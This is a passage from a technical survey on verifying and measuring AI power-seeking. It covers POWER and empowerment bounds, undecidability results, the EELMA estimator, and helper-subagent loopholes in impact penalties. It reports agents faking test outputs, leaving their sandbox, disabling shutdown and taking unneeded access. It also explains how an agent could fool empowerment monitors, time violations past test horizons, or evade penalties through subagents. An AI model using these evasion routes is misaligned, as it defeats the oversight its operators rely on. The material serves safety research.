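Empowerment is at most the largest of these divergences. This is because the information an action carries about the outcome equals the average divergence of each action's outcome distribution from the overall outcome distribution. Measuring from any other distribution cannot lower that average, and the average cannot exceed the largest divergence.

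At H, let q give each of the three endings a probability of 1/3. Every action leads to one ending with certainty, so its divergence from q is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which equals H's empowerment. A poor choice of q still gives a valid bound. For example, if q gives the endings probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the largest divergence is 2 bits.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm produces such a q in every round, so each round gives a lower and an upper bound on empowerment. When disabling the shutdown works only half the time, one-step empowerment at S is 0.322 bits. The first round bounds it between 0.311 and 0.415 bits, and the second between 0.317 and 0.381. A verifier can stop as soon as the upper bound is below the ceiling.

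The certificate is short, but checking it requires calculating a divergence for every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Jung and colleagues looked only three steps ahead, so they had just 216 sequences to consider from each of the taxi world's 500 states.

A looser bound avoids this growth. The verifier treats the whole path of states as the outcome and lets the agent react to what it sees. The divergence of a path is then the sum of the divergences of its steps, so the verifier can pick one reference distribution for each state and treat each step's divergence as a reward. The largest total any policy can collect is an upper bound on closed-loop empowerment, and the verifier can compute and certify it one step at a time, as it would an optimal value.

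At S, for example, suppose the reference gives D a probability of 1/4 and H 3/4, and at H gives each ending 1/3. Doing nothing gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Disabling the shutdown gives 0.415 bits and the next choice gives 1.585, which also total 2. The bound again equals S's two-step empowerment. The computation grows in proportion to the horizon, and the result also bounds open-loop empowerment, which is never larger. The drawback is that the bound also counts harmless variety along the way, as it did for the agent with the lamp.

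### Models too large to list

All these certificates need at least one number per state, and the number of states grows quickly as a system gains parts. A machine with 30 independent on/off settings has more than a billion states. Twenty copies of the shutdown example, running side by side, have about 3.7 quadrillion joint states.

Some of these models still have short certificates. If the 20 machines don't affect each other, and a goal's reward is the sum of a reward for each machine, the verifier can use a list of six numbers for each machine and add one number from each list to get the value for a joint state. These sums satisfy the Bellman inequality in every joint state, so the certificate needs only 120 numbers. When the machines interact, a sum of simple functions may still satisfy the inequality, though with some slack. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) verified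 an algorithm that approximates values with a small set of weights. On a test problem with parts connected in a ring, its checker validated linear programs with tens of thousands of constraints. For larger rings, the solver's precise mode could not find an exact solution to check.

This affects the choice of goals. The goal of locking people out of any one of the 20 machines has a short description that a compact certificate might be able to use. Independent uniform rewards over the joint states have no structure, so writing down one sampled goal would take 3.7 quadrillion random numbers. A verifier could instead draw a separate reward for each setting of each machine, but that would change the goal distribution and therefore the POWER values.

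Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it would ever perform a forbidden operation. If each program may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can always decide by running the program for T steps in isolation, but no gatekeeper that is right about every program can be much faster. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any verdict reached before the time limit is wrong.

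A program with m bits of memory can go through as many as 2^m states before it repeats itself, so checking such programs can take on the order of 2^m steps. This argument doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard. But it covers only the worst case, and in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such obstructions were rare. Random programs may not be a good guide to an AI system that writes its own code and has information about how the checker works. A fast checker can still be safe if it is allowed to return "unknown" and the operator treats that result as a refusal.

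### Hidden states and long memories

Some questions cannot be answered by any algorithm, even for a small model with known probabilities. Suppose a machine has a set of buttons, each of which moves it from one state to another with known probabilities. An operator who cannot see the state wants to know how likely the best sequence of presses is to reach a target. *Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable* (Elkouss and Pérez-García, 2016) describes a family of such machines with 5 buttons and 62 states. In every one, the best achievable probability is either at least some level λ or at most λ/2, and no program can decide which is true in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon had used an earlier result of this kind to prove that planning under partial observation is undecidable.

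This difficulty affects only some specifications. For a ceiling on the AI's power, the verifier can safely assume that the agent sees everything. For a floor based on attainment probabilities, the designer supplies a model of how the person behaves. If that model and the AI's policy both have finite memory, nothing remains to optimise, and the verifier can calculate the probabilities by solving linear equations. The difficulty remains for a floor defined by the best a person could do with limited information.

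Discounting also helps, because the future after n steps contributes at most γⁿ to POWER. At γ = 0.99, a verifier can ignore everything beyond 459 steps with an error of at most 0.01. This lets it approximate POWER for an agent with limited information, although the number of possible plans grows enormously with each step.

Empowerment has a similar limit. Elkouss and Pérez-García turn each panel of buttons into a communication channel. One part of the input presses the buttons, and another carries a message. The receiver gets the message if the hidden machine is in a target state, and random noise otherwise. With buttons added for resetting the machine and for holding it still, the channel's capacity equals the best achievable probability of reaching the target. Therefore, no algorithm can calculate the capacity of every such channel to within 0.2 bits per use, even when the channels have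 only 10 inputs, 2 outputs and 62 memory states.

Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2020), in *Shannon Meets Turing*, extend this result to channels with as few as two inputs, two outputs and two states. They prove that for some of these channels, computable upper and lower bounds can never meet. Their result applies to algorithms that receive the probabilities as real numbers, to any required precision, whereas Elkouss and Pérez-García's holds even when the probabilities are exact fractions. A channel with only one state has no memory, and its capacity is computable.

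Both results concern the long-run rate of communication over unlimited use. Empowerment at a fixed horizon is the capacity of a single finite table, so it stays computable, though the computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps. A verifier can't expect a general method for finding the long-run value of empowerment per step when the agent can't see the state. Boche and colleagues point out that in 2020 nobody knew this value even for the trapdoor channel, a simple two-state example, though the capacity with feedback gave an upper bound. The step-by-step bound on closed-loop empowerment is an upper bound of the same kind.

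### When the model is a program

A language-model agent that can run code has no fixed table of states. Nayebi proves that when the agent and its environment can be arbitrary programs, no algorithm can always correctly decide whether there is any chance that the agent will ever violate corrigibility, for example by disabling its off switch. Given any program P, he builds an agent that does nothing visible while it runs P and misbehaves only if P halts. Deciding whether this agent is safe would therefore settle whether P halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

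The same construction works for power. H gets an extra exit that leads to the lockout state and opens only when P halts. The lockout is the only goal, and there is no other way to reach it. As γ approaches 1, the agent's POWER approaches 1 if P halts and stays at 0 otherwise, so no algorithm can approximate this limit for every P. With γ fixed at 0.99, running the model for 459 steps gives POWER to within 0.01, but a lockout that becomes possible only after a thousand steps hardly affects this value.

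The impossibility is asymmetric, however. Pérez-Acle points out that watching a program will eventually reveal any forbidden operation it performs, while no amount of watching can clear every safe program. Nayebi extends his theorem to verifiers that can consult oversight schemes such as debate between AI systems, but he gets this asymmetry backwards. In the proof, he works out how hard it is to recognise agents that never misbehave, then attributes that difficulty to recognising agents that do.

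An undecidability theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular agents. A developer can prove that one specific program never disables its off switch, and can design the program to make the proof easy. Nayebi lists restricting agents to a class that a verifier can handle as one way around the theorem, but he thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction and instead limits the number of steps.

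### The decidable island

Nayebi calls the result a "decidable island". He fixes a horizon, measured in steps, and defines an agent as safe if the probability of a violation within that horizon is exactly zero. He claims that a randomised algorithm can decide safety while protecting private data, and can do so in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. He also says the method suits horizons of thousands of tokens.

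The algorithm in his appendix simulates the agent many times, records whether each run contained a violation, and adds random noise to each record for privacy. If the average is below 1/4, the verifier declares the agent safe.

This procedure doesn't decide the property he defined. An agent that disables its off switch in 10 percent of runs is unsafe by his definition, but with enough runs the average will settle near 0.1 and the verifier will declare the agent safe, with more certainty as the runs increase. The number of runs in the proof depends on the privacy setting and the desired confidence, not on the smallest probability of violation that matters.

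The error bound in the proof is also too loose. It guarantees only that the average is within 1/2 of the true probability. A perfectly safe agent could therefore have an average of 0.3 and fail, and an agent that misbehaves in 70 percent of runs could have an average of 0.2 and pass. Tightening the bound to less than 1/4 fixes both cases. The procedure then separates agents that never misbehave from agents that misbehave at least half the time, but it needs the assumption that no agent falls in between, which Nayebi doesn't make.

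A better algorithm is unlikely to rescue the claim. Consider an agent that holds a logical formula with 50 variables. It tosses a coin to set each variable, and disables its off switch only if the result satisfies the formula. This agent is safe exactly when the formula has no solution. If there is one solution, the chance of a violation is 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, which is too small to detect in any practical number of runs. An efficient method for distinguishing that chance from zero would solve the satisfiability problem, and with it every problem in the class NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

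If n independent runs contain no violation, the verifier can still make the weaker claim that the violation probability is at most ln(1/δ)/n, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong. With about 138,000 such runs, it can rule out probabilities above 1 in 10,000 with a one-in-a-million chance of error. Ruling out probabilities above one in a million with 95 percent confidence takes about 3 million runs if the verifier sees the results without noise, and trillions if it adds Nayebi's privacy noise to every run.

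These figures describe one agent's behavior in a simulated environment over a fixed number of steps, H, so an agent that waits until step H + 1 to disable its off switch passes every run.

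## Can any of these quantities be measured for language-model agents?

Researchers have to estimate the power of a language-model agent on the open web from what the agent does, because there is no table of states from which to compute an exact bound.

### POWER for agents that make mistakes

Standard POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that this can give odd results. Some policy has a person picking the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. They therefore define a second version, which uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal:

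POWER for this agent(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[ value of the agent's own policy at s′ ], where s′ is the next state and the average runs over goals

In their example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Half of them lead from the start to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third ending, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error soon finds three of the endings, but it has almost no chance of finding the two with a single action each. With independent uniform rewards and a far-sighted agent, POWER is:

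| What the agent knows | Start | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three endings | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All five endings | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The agent that knows three endings has more POWER on the left, while a perfect agent has more on the right. An agent can also gain this kind of POWER just by learning, so its POWER could exceed a limit without the agent changing anything in its environment.

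### Task success as a measure of POWER

For an agent that takes instructions, the policy for a goal is what the agent does when asked to pursue it. If each goal is a task that the agent either completes or fails, and delay doesn't matter, its POWER is its average success rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the main benchmark score for agents in the same way, as the fraction of tasks whose goal the agent achieves. Ordinary benchmarks therefore already estimate POWER, with their task lists as the goal distribution.

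This lets an evaluator put an upper bound on the true average. If the evaluator draws 600 tasks at random from the distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 percent confidence that the true average is no more than 0.05 above the measured one. An evaluator could also run the same tasks with and without an administrator's password and treat the difference between the two averages as the power that the password adds.

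But the bound applies only to the agent as tested. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures how success varies with the number of attempts allowed and the rounds of interaction allowed in each attempt. An agent that completes a task in 10 percent of attempts has an 88 percent chance of completing it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The prompt also affects the score. In tests by Azarm and colleagues, GPT-5-mini completed 20 percent of its tasks with the basic prompt and 38 percent when the prompt warned that someone would review its approach for shortcuts. They could not tell whether the model tried harder or cheated more. In one task, it failed to build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that produced the outputs the tests looked for. Cheating like this inflates the score. Refusals and deliberate failures lower it because the evaluator can't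 distinguish them from inability.

A limit on average success at ordinary tasks would also rule out competent agents, because an obedient agent that completes every task has a POWER of 1. A safety limit would have to use tasks from a short list of named dangers, so measuring it would amount to testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Estimating empowerment from text

Writing tasks takes a lot of work, and an agent may pursue something that isn't on the list. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, avoid goals by estimating effective empowerment. They take one action and the state that the agent reaches a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely, and ask how much information the action carries about that state:

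effective empowerment = average of log₂[ P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state) ]

All these probabilities come from the agent's actual policy, so the result depends on how much its choices vary. In state S of the shutdown example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to disable the shutdown scores 0.9 bits. An agent that always disables it scores 0, as does one that never disables it.

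In a small game, a researcher can count how often each state follows each action. Counting fails with text, because the same situation has many possible descriptions. The method of Song and colleagues, EELMA, replaces counting with four steps:

1. Collect many runs. From each run, sample an observation, the action the agent took, and a later observation.
2. Use a pretrained language model with a small trainable part to turn each text into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions of the same situation should get similar embeddings.
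3. Train two scores to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains later observations from other runs. The first score uses only the current observation, and the second also uses the action. Researchers call this contrastive training, and the objective here is InfoNCE.
4. Subtract the first score from the second, and average the difference over all the samples.

Ideally, each score is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely the later observation is in this context than in general. Suppose a page of customer records is twice as likely as usual given the page the agent is on, and eight times as likely given that page and the agent's click. The scores are 1 bit and 3 bits. The difference of 2 bits means the click made the records page four times as likely.

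### How well the estimates track performance

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games in which they could also calculate empowerment by counting. GPT-4o-mini moved around a grid with boxes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. For individual states, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values.

They then had a language model reword the observations. The counting method's typical error rose to 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, while EELMA's was 0.05 and 0.13. However, an appendix lists EELMA's average estimate for the reworded puzzle as 0.025 bits, when the true average was 0.295. That would be a serious underestimate, and it is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13.

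The next test used WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites. Four models attempted tasks on a code-hosting site, a forum modelled on Reddit, a shop and its administration panel. On every site except the shop, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The shop showed no clear relationship, and Song and colleagues suspect that reasoning about prices limited performance there more than finding pages did.

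Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in seven. Simpler measures did worse. The best, based on the variety of states the agent visited, had a correlation of 0.16.

The reward in these comparisons shrinks with every step the agent takes. Plain success rates give a less flattering picture, as three of the models show on the Reddit copy:

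| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest estimate, so anyone using the estimate to decide which model needed the closest supervision would have put o3 last.

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had an estimate similar to those of o3 and GPT-4o-mini. In about 40 percent of its runs it left the test site for outside websites, often the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it found there raised its estimate. Song and colleagues regard the estimate as inflated, which is reasonable if it is meant to predict task performance. As a safety signal it seems about right, because someone should investigate an agent that leaves its sandbox.

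EELMA's empowerment estimates are harder to defend on the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents call software tools. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 handled airline and retail requests. On the airline tasks, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3 to 7 percent of the time, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment. They invented invalid tool calls, each of which produced a different error message, and EELMA counted this variety as influence. Exact empowerment is also inflated when someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, because each action then produces a different record.

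### Detecting a login

In the experiment closest to power-seeking, the shop's administration panel no longer logged the agent in automatically, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and in none of 20 when it couldn't.

Valid login entries scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid ones −0.094. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 and −0.112. Usernames showed a gap too, but it was not statistically significant. This result is promising because EELMA had no list of important actions and received no reward for logging in.

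The true quantity can't fall below zero, so the negative score is an error, and it is about a third as large as the score for a valid entry. The averages don't show how many logins an alarm set at a given level would catch. Because the task required the login, the experiment shows that the score can respond when an agent gains access, but not that it can distinguish authorised from unauthorised access.

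These models are old; the newest, o3, came out in April 2025. None of them completed more than about 17 percent of the tasks on any WebArena site, so the correlations may not hold for agents that usually succeed. Azarm and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they counted acts that judges considered power-seeking and did not estimate POWER or empowerment. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for estimating empowerment and tests it on simulated robots and mazes.

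### Why an estimate can't certify a ceiling

A ceiling on an AI's power requires an upper bound, and a floor under people's power requires a lower one. EELMA provides neither.

Each of EELMA's two training objectives is a lower bound on an amount of information, and often a loose one. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the true amount is 2 bits, the InfoNCE objective can't exceed 1.19 bits with 4 candidates to choose from, or 1.93 bits with 64. EELMA subtracts one approximate score from the other, so its final estimate can be too high or too low.

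Training also doesn't correct the overall level of the scores in a given context, because adding 5 to every candidate's score leaves their ranking and the gaps between them unchanged. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such added terms can bias the estimate, but say that they vanish with perfect training and an unlimited number of candidates. The analysis by Ryu and colleagues implies that they need not vanish. To fix the level of the scores, Ryu and colleagues add one more possible answer during training, "none of these is the true one". This should make the estimate more accurate, but it wouldn't make it an upper bound.

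A better estimator can't solve the problem without further assumptions, because samples can miss rare behaviour that carries a lot of information. Suppose an agent does the same harmless thing in almost every run, but in 1 run out of 10,000 it writes a random file of 1,000 tokens that stays on the server. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this adds about 1.7 bits to its effective empowerment, more than an agent at H has in the shutdown example. An evaluator who watches 10,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it and so estimating 0. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) proves that samples alone are not generally enough to estimate mutual information accurately.

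When mutual information is large, even a lower bound on it is hard to estimate. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a lower bound estimated from N samples must hold with 99 percent confidence for every possible distribution, it will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 47 bits for a million samples. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) reports that the number of samples needed by estimators like EELMA's grows exponentially with the true information, so the agents with the most influence are the hardest to measure.

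### What the agent did and what it could do

Even a perfect estimate of effective empowerment would describe only the agent's actual behaviour. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate in the grid game fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The agent still had the same moves available, and anyone could have restored its influence by putting the instruction back.

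Garg and colleagues warn that an estimate of empowerment for the current policy can be a very weak bound on the maximum. Their method uses only recorded data to search for a policy that maximises empowerment. It learns 50 distinct skills and measures how well the later states reveal which skill the agent used. The result can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, even if the agent's true empowerment is higher. Computing the true maximum was intractable, so they could only check whether the results looked sensible, for instance whether empowerment was higher at a maze's junctions than in its dead ends. When they adapted EELMA to the same data, its estimates were noisy and captured only the broad pattern.

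Empowerment has a simple upper bound because, as McAllester and Stratos note, the information that two quantities share can't exceed the entropy of either one. If an agent can write 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, its empowerment through that text is at most 1,000 × log₂ 100,000, or about 16,600 bits. But the figure is the same for a chatbot with no tools as for an agent that controls a power station, so a limit on empowerment based on it would be useless.

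A developer can tighten this bound for effective empowerment by using the model's token probabilities to measure how predictable its text is. If each token has an average entropy of 0.3 bits given everything before it, 1,000 tokens carry at most 300 bits. Making the model always choose its most likely token would reduce the bound to zero, but the agent would still disable the shutdown if those tokens formed a command to do so.

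A useful upper bound on true empowerment has to use information about how the environment responds to each action. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) gives tighter bounds when the probabilities of those responses are known. For a web agent, these probabilities would have to cover the behaviour of every website, server and person it can reach.

### What monitoring can gain

A monitor doesn't need a guaranteed bound if its signal usually rises when an agent gains access, because the rise shows a person where to look. MATS's *EELMA*, the project page from the research training programme where the work began, lists monitoring for power-seeking among the method's intended uses. Adding the method to existing tests would take few extra resources. For WebArena, training the estimator added about 5 percent to the resources needed to collect the runs, and the estimates stabilised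 with roughly half the data.

The estimator could pick out moments for a second check. In the *SysAdmin* tests, a language model flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. The model flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took 5 or fewer. Reviewers with limited time could start with long runs in which the empowerment estimate jumps.

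Before relying on such an alarm, an operator should test it on runs where the agent is known to have gained access and measure how many it misses. The absence of an alarm would still be weak evidence of safety, especially if developers had trained the agent to keep its score low. The agent could lower its score by becoming more predictable while keeping all its passwords.

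## Would a bound on power show that an agent does not seek it?

Even a perfect certificate would show only how much power an agent has, but whether the agent seeks power depends on its disposition. An agent with little power may want more, and one that gains a lot of power can do so for an innocent reason.

### More POWER is not always the better choice

An optimal agent doesn't always move to the state with the most POWER. In the detour example from Turner and colleagues, moving to the junction with a POWER of 3/4, rather than to the state with a POWER of 2/3, is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

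An example with a small building gives these numbers. From the entrance, the agent can step into a lobby or a stairwell. It can stay in the lobby forever or go on to the stairwell, which leads to two rooms that it can't leave. The agent can therefore settle in any of three places from the lobby and two from the stairwell, so if it is far-sighted, its POWER is 3/4 in the lobby and 2/3 in the stairwell. But the lobby is the better first move only if the agent likes the lobby best, which happens one time in three, and with any other goal, going there first wastes a step.

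POWER averages how well the agent could do, while the probability is the share of goals for which a move is best. If a verifier limited POWER after the first move to 0.7, two thirds of these agents would pass and one third would fail. Yet they all take the quickest route to their favourite place, and none of them values having options.

### Access that the task requires

Useful work often requires an agent to gain power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) mentions a robotic cartographer that people would want to prevent its own deactivation. In the shutdown example, if the operator asks for A2, the agent has to disable the shutdown and pass through H, which raises its POWER to 3/4, compared with 1/2 after inaction. An agent that disables the shutdown against instructions gains the same amount, so any limit on POWER that stops the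 disobedient agent also stops the obedient one.

A tight bound on power therefore blocks harmless agents, but a looser one may still be worth having. Thorstad distinguishes pursuing power from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Most people want to be paid, for example, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. A bound that held in the real environment would limit how much power an agent could gain, whatever its motives, but it would not show whether the agent seeks power.

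### Lack of opportunity, lack of skill

If we remove the agent's "disable" action at S, the machine always shuts down. An agent that would disable the shutdown at the first chance then behaves exactly like one that never would, and both have a POWER of 1/2. No calculation on this model can distinguish them, because their policies differ only in a situation that the model leaves out. If an administrator later lets both agents edit the task scheduler, only the first will use that permission to stay on.

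An agent may also have the opportunity to gain power but lack the skill. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whichever of the game's items the designer rewards. Its agents would appear not to seek more options even if the reward favoured exploring. Go-Explore, an algorithm published in 2021, explores far better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect its agents to leave the room whenever the reward makes that worthwhile.

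They argued in 2022 that training agents was not yet dangerous because the agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. By 2026, some of the language models that Azarm and colleagues put in charge of a Linux machine were taking access their tasks didn't need.

Standard POWER assumes the agent acts optimally, so a lack of skill can't lower it. Task success rates estimate a version that uses the agent's own policy. That version can be low because the agent lacks skill or because its situation limits what it can achieve, and it may rise after the next round of training.

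A skilled agent might also avoid seeking power while it is being tested. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and would seek power more directly once it detected that training had ended. This is a prediction about future systems, and the paper presents part of it as speculation. If it is right, low measured power during testing is only weak evidence that an agent will not seek power after deployment.

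### Building a helper

An agent can also keep its own power low and have another program pursue its goal. Suppose the agent at S has one more action, which launches a helper program on a second machine and lets the agent's own machine shut down. The helper always brings about A2. Only one ending is then possible, so the agent has a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of 0 bits, the same as after doing nothing. A limit on power gained relative to inaction would forbid disabling the shutdown but allow launching the helper, although an agent that wants A2 gets it either way.

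AUP does better in this case because it measures each auxiliary goal separately and would register that A2 had become easier to attain. But a more carefully designed helper can evade AUP as well, as Stuart Armstrong showed in a series of blog posts. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), one of the series, has a particularly simple example.

An agent in a long corridor earns a reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain special squares, and any robot that steps on one can teleport from then on. Teleporting represents great power. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that robots can reach only by teleporting, so the attainable utility for that reward depends on how close the agent is to a special square. With a heavy penalty on changes in this attainable utility, the agent zigzags down the corridor and always stays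 two moves from the nearest special square, as the designer intended.

Now suppose there are spare parts nearby. The agent builds a second robot without changing its own distance from the squares. This incurs no penalty, because the agent's best route to the red button is still to walk to a square itself. The new robot steps on a square, teleports to the blue button and presses it. Meanwhile the original agent does nothing, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline.

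Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) gives the general recipe:

1. Build the helper without making any auxiliary goal easier or harder for the agent itself.
2. Before switching it on, program it to leave those values unchanged for as long as the penalty looks ahead, for example by idling for two turns.
3. Switch it on, and do nothing from then on.

Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily help. If the penalty simulates the agent following some test policy for many steps, the agent can program the helper to behave while the agent follows that policy and to act freely otherwise. This workaround fails if the test policy is to do nothing, because the helper then can't tell the simulation from reality.

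The result also depends on whether the penalty is for gains or losses. Under the inaction baseline, a helper that obeys orders adds to the agent's attainable utility, because the agent could order it to pursue an auxiliary goal. To avoid a penalty for gains, the agent has to give up control of the helper. A penalty for losses is harder to avoid, because if the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button itself and is penalised for the loss. Armstrong concludes that helpers mostly defeat AUP's limit on gaining power but leave relative reachability, which penalises only losses, largely intact.

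The agent can get the same effect without a helper by restricting its own future actions. In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent that has made itself unable to turn while walking can go right past the red button without becoming any more able to step on it.

### Replies to the helper problem

The designer could count the helper's power as well, but would then have to define what a helper is, and a helper may not have anything like a policy. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling towards the blue button would serve just as well, and that it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it pursued a different goal.

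A commenter on his post considered dropping the comparison with inaction and penalising the level of attainable utility itself. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals because, as the commenter noted, the penalty can't distinguish a helper from a human.

Turner proposed using the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward. Building a helper that makes the task much easier would then raise the quantity that the penalty measures. Armstrong replied that the penalty is still zero whenever the agent does nothing, so it has no effect once the helper exists. The agent can also avoid a penalty during construction by programming the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. At every step, the available reward is then the same whether the agent continues building or pauses.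 Turner accepted that his improvements had not solved the problem, though he expected a better design to do so.

A minimum level of power for people is harder to get around with this trick, because it depends on what people can still do, regardless of who or what takes their options away. It still requires a dynamics model that includes the helper.

### What the theorems say about trained agents

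The permutation theorems of 2021 are about optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with *retargetability*. A decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter can switch its choice from the first set to the second. If n different rearrangements each do this, and they never produce the same parameter twice, then at least n times as many rearranged versions of any parameter make the procedure favour the second set as make it favour the first.

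In the shutdown example, if a far-sighted agent prefers D, swapping D's reward with that of A1, A2 or A3 would make it prefer that ending instead. At least three versions of the reward function therefore favour staying on for every one that favours shutting down. This answers the 2021 paper's question of whether more relabellings mean a stronger tendency. It also makes the result more sensitive to how the modeller describes the states, because splitting A1 into eight differently coloured endings raises the ratio to 10 to 1.

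The theorem covers perfect planners, procedures that choose at random and some that learn by trial and error, but not a procedure that always makes the same choice. An agent's tendencies also depend on what the parameter applies to. Suppose an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down. If it picks the move with the highest immediate reward, then for every version of the reward that makes it climb down, at least four make it choose another move, so this retargetable agent tends to die.

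Krakovna and Kramar derive a tendency for trained agents to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations by considering every goal that fits the agent's training. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit. The rewards of states the agent never visited can't affect its behaviour in training, so swapping the shutdown state's reward with another unvisited state's gives a goal that fits equally well. If n such swaps each turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it, the goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour it by at least n to 1.

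Their model also puts shutdown at a disadvantage, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. At γ = 0.9, staying in a neighbouring state forever yields a discounted total of ten times that state's reward, so shutdown is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times as large as the neighbour's. In the running example, D gives a reward at every step, so it does not have this disadvantage.

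Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training gives the agent a goal, that this goal is a random choice from those that fit its training, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training. They call for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold. The random choice seems the hardest to defend, since training may strongly favour some goals over others that fit equally well.

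Thorstad makes a similar objection. He expects goals to generalise better as training covers more situations, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is some evidence of moral understanding, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model does with real tools.

He also objects that the 2021 theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that the step from there to what people fear, gathering resources at other agents' expense, is a conjecture. Tarsney, who defends a version of the convergence claim, says that he isn't defending the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

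Turner's view of the theorems has changed. Turner (2022) wrote in his thesis summary that a deployed agent would very probably resist correction. In their paper, Turner and Tadepalli caution that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues that reward. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment, and he considers the retargetability results more likely to apply to real systems.

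The main limit for a verifier is that all these results are counts of agents that might have existed. As Turner and Tadepalli put it, retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the trained policy. A 3 to 1 majority among possible agents may be a reason to inspect a particular agent, but the verifier would still need to inspect it to find out whether it seeks power.

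### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

A requirement on the policy would come closer to the disposition than a ceiling does. It could compare the agent with a reference policy that does the same task acceptably:

expected POWER at step t under the agent's policy ≤ expected POWER at step t under the reference policy + ε, for every step t

Here ε is a small tolerance. In the shutdown example, the reference policy follows the operator's instructions. The table applies the requirement with independent uniform rewards and ε = 0.01.

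| Operator's request | What the agent does | POWER after one step | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring about A2 | disables the shutdown, picks 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | pass |
| Allow the shutdown | disables the shutdown | 0.75 | 0.50 | fail |
| Bring about A2 | disables the shutdown, picks 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | pass |
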